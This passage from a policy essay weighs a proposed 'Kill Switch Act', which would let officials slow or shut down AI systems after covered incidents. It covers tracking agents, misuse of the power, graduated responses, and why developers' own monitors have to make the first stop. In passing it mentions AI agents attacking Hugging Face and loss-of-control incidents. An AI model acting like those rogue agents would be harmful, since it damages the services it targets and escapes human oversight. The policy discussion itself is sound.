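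This is a good reason not to rely on the switch alone, but the switch is still worth having because the serious incidents of 2026 came from models that their developers hosted. For copies that developers don't host, it is more useful to find out who is running them. In September, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill that would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Hugging Face could have called OpenAI a week earlier if it had known whose agents were attacking it.

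A more troubling objection is that officials could misuse the power or use it on poor evidence. The suspension of Fable 5 in June, over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor, gives developers some reason to worry. The Kill Switch Act would be narrower than the export controls that officials used then. It requires a covered incident first, and nobody reported any deaths, damage or loss of control in June. But because the bill amends the Homeland Security Act, it would leave the export controls in place, and officials could use them to avoid the bill's conditions. Requiring officials to give reasons for an order, and a court to review it within days, would give developers some protection without delaying the stop.

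When a government shuts down a public model, it also harms every business and person using it, whereas a laboratory that pauses a research job on a false alarm loses some computing time. Officials therefore need either stronger evidence or a gentler first step. The bill allows for a gentler step, with responses that range from slowing a system to shutting it down, depending on how serious the incident is. This would help only if developers had built and tested the intermediate steps, and Anthropic had no suitable one ready in June.

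A government order is too slow to be the first means of stopping a system. The Fable 5 order took officials most of a day, and at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take nearly 6,000 actions in a full day. The developer's own monitors and staff therefore have to make the first stop, and the legal power is mainly useful when a developer refuses to act or can't agree with officials about the danger. The bill's requirement to preserve forensic records could later help whoever has to decide whether the system is safe to turn back on.
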